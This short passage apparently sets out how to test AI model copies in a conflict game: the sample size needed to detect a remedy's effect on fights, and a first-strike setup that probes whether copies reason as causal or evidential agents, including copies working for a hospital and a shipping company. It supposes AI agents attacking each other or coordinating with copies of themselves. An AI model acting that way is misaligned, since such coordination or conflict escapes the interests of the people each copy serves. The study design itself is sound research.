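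To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fights from 25% to 10% of games, a tester would need about 100 games with the remedy and 100 without. With 20 of each, the test would usually miss it. The tester should repeat the games with several wordings and cover stories, and swap the copies' roles. The tester should also first ask each copy what a fight is worth to it, to separate misunderstandings from decisions.

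To learn which decision theory a model follows, the tester could run the first-strike version under three conditions, telling each agent that its opponent is a copy with the same instructions, that its opponent is an unrelated model, or nothing about its opponent. A causal agent that expects an attack will attack in all three. An evidential agent should attack less often when told it faces a copy, provided it expects their choices to match. The tester can compare that expectation with how often the copies choose alike, including when one works for a hospital and the other for a shipping company.
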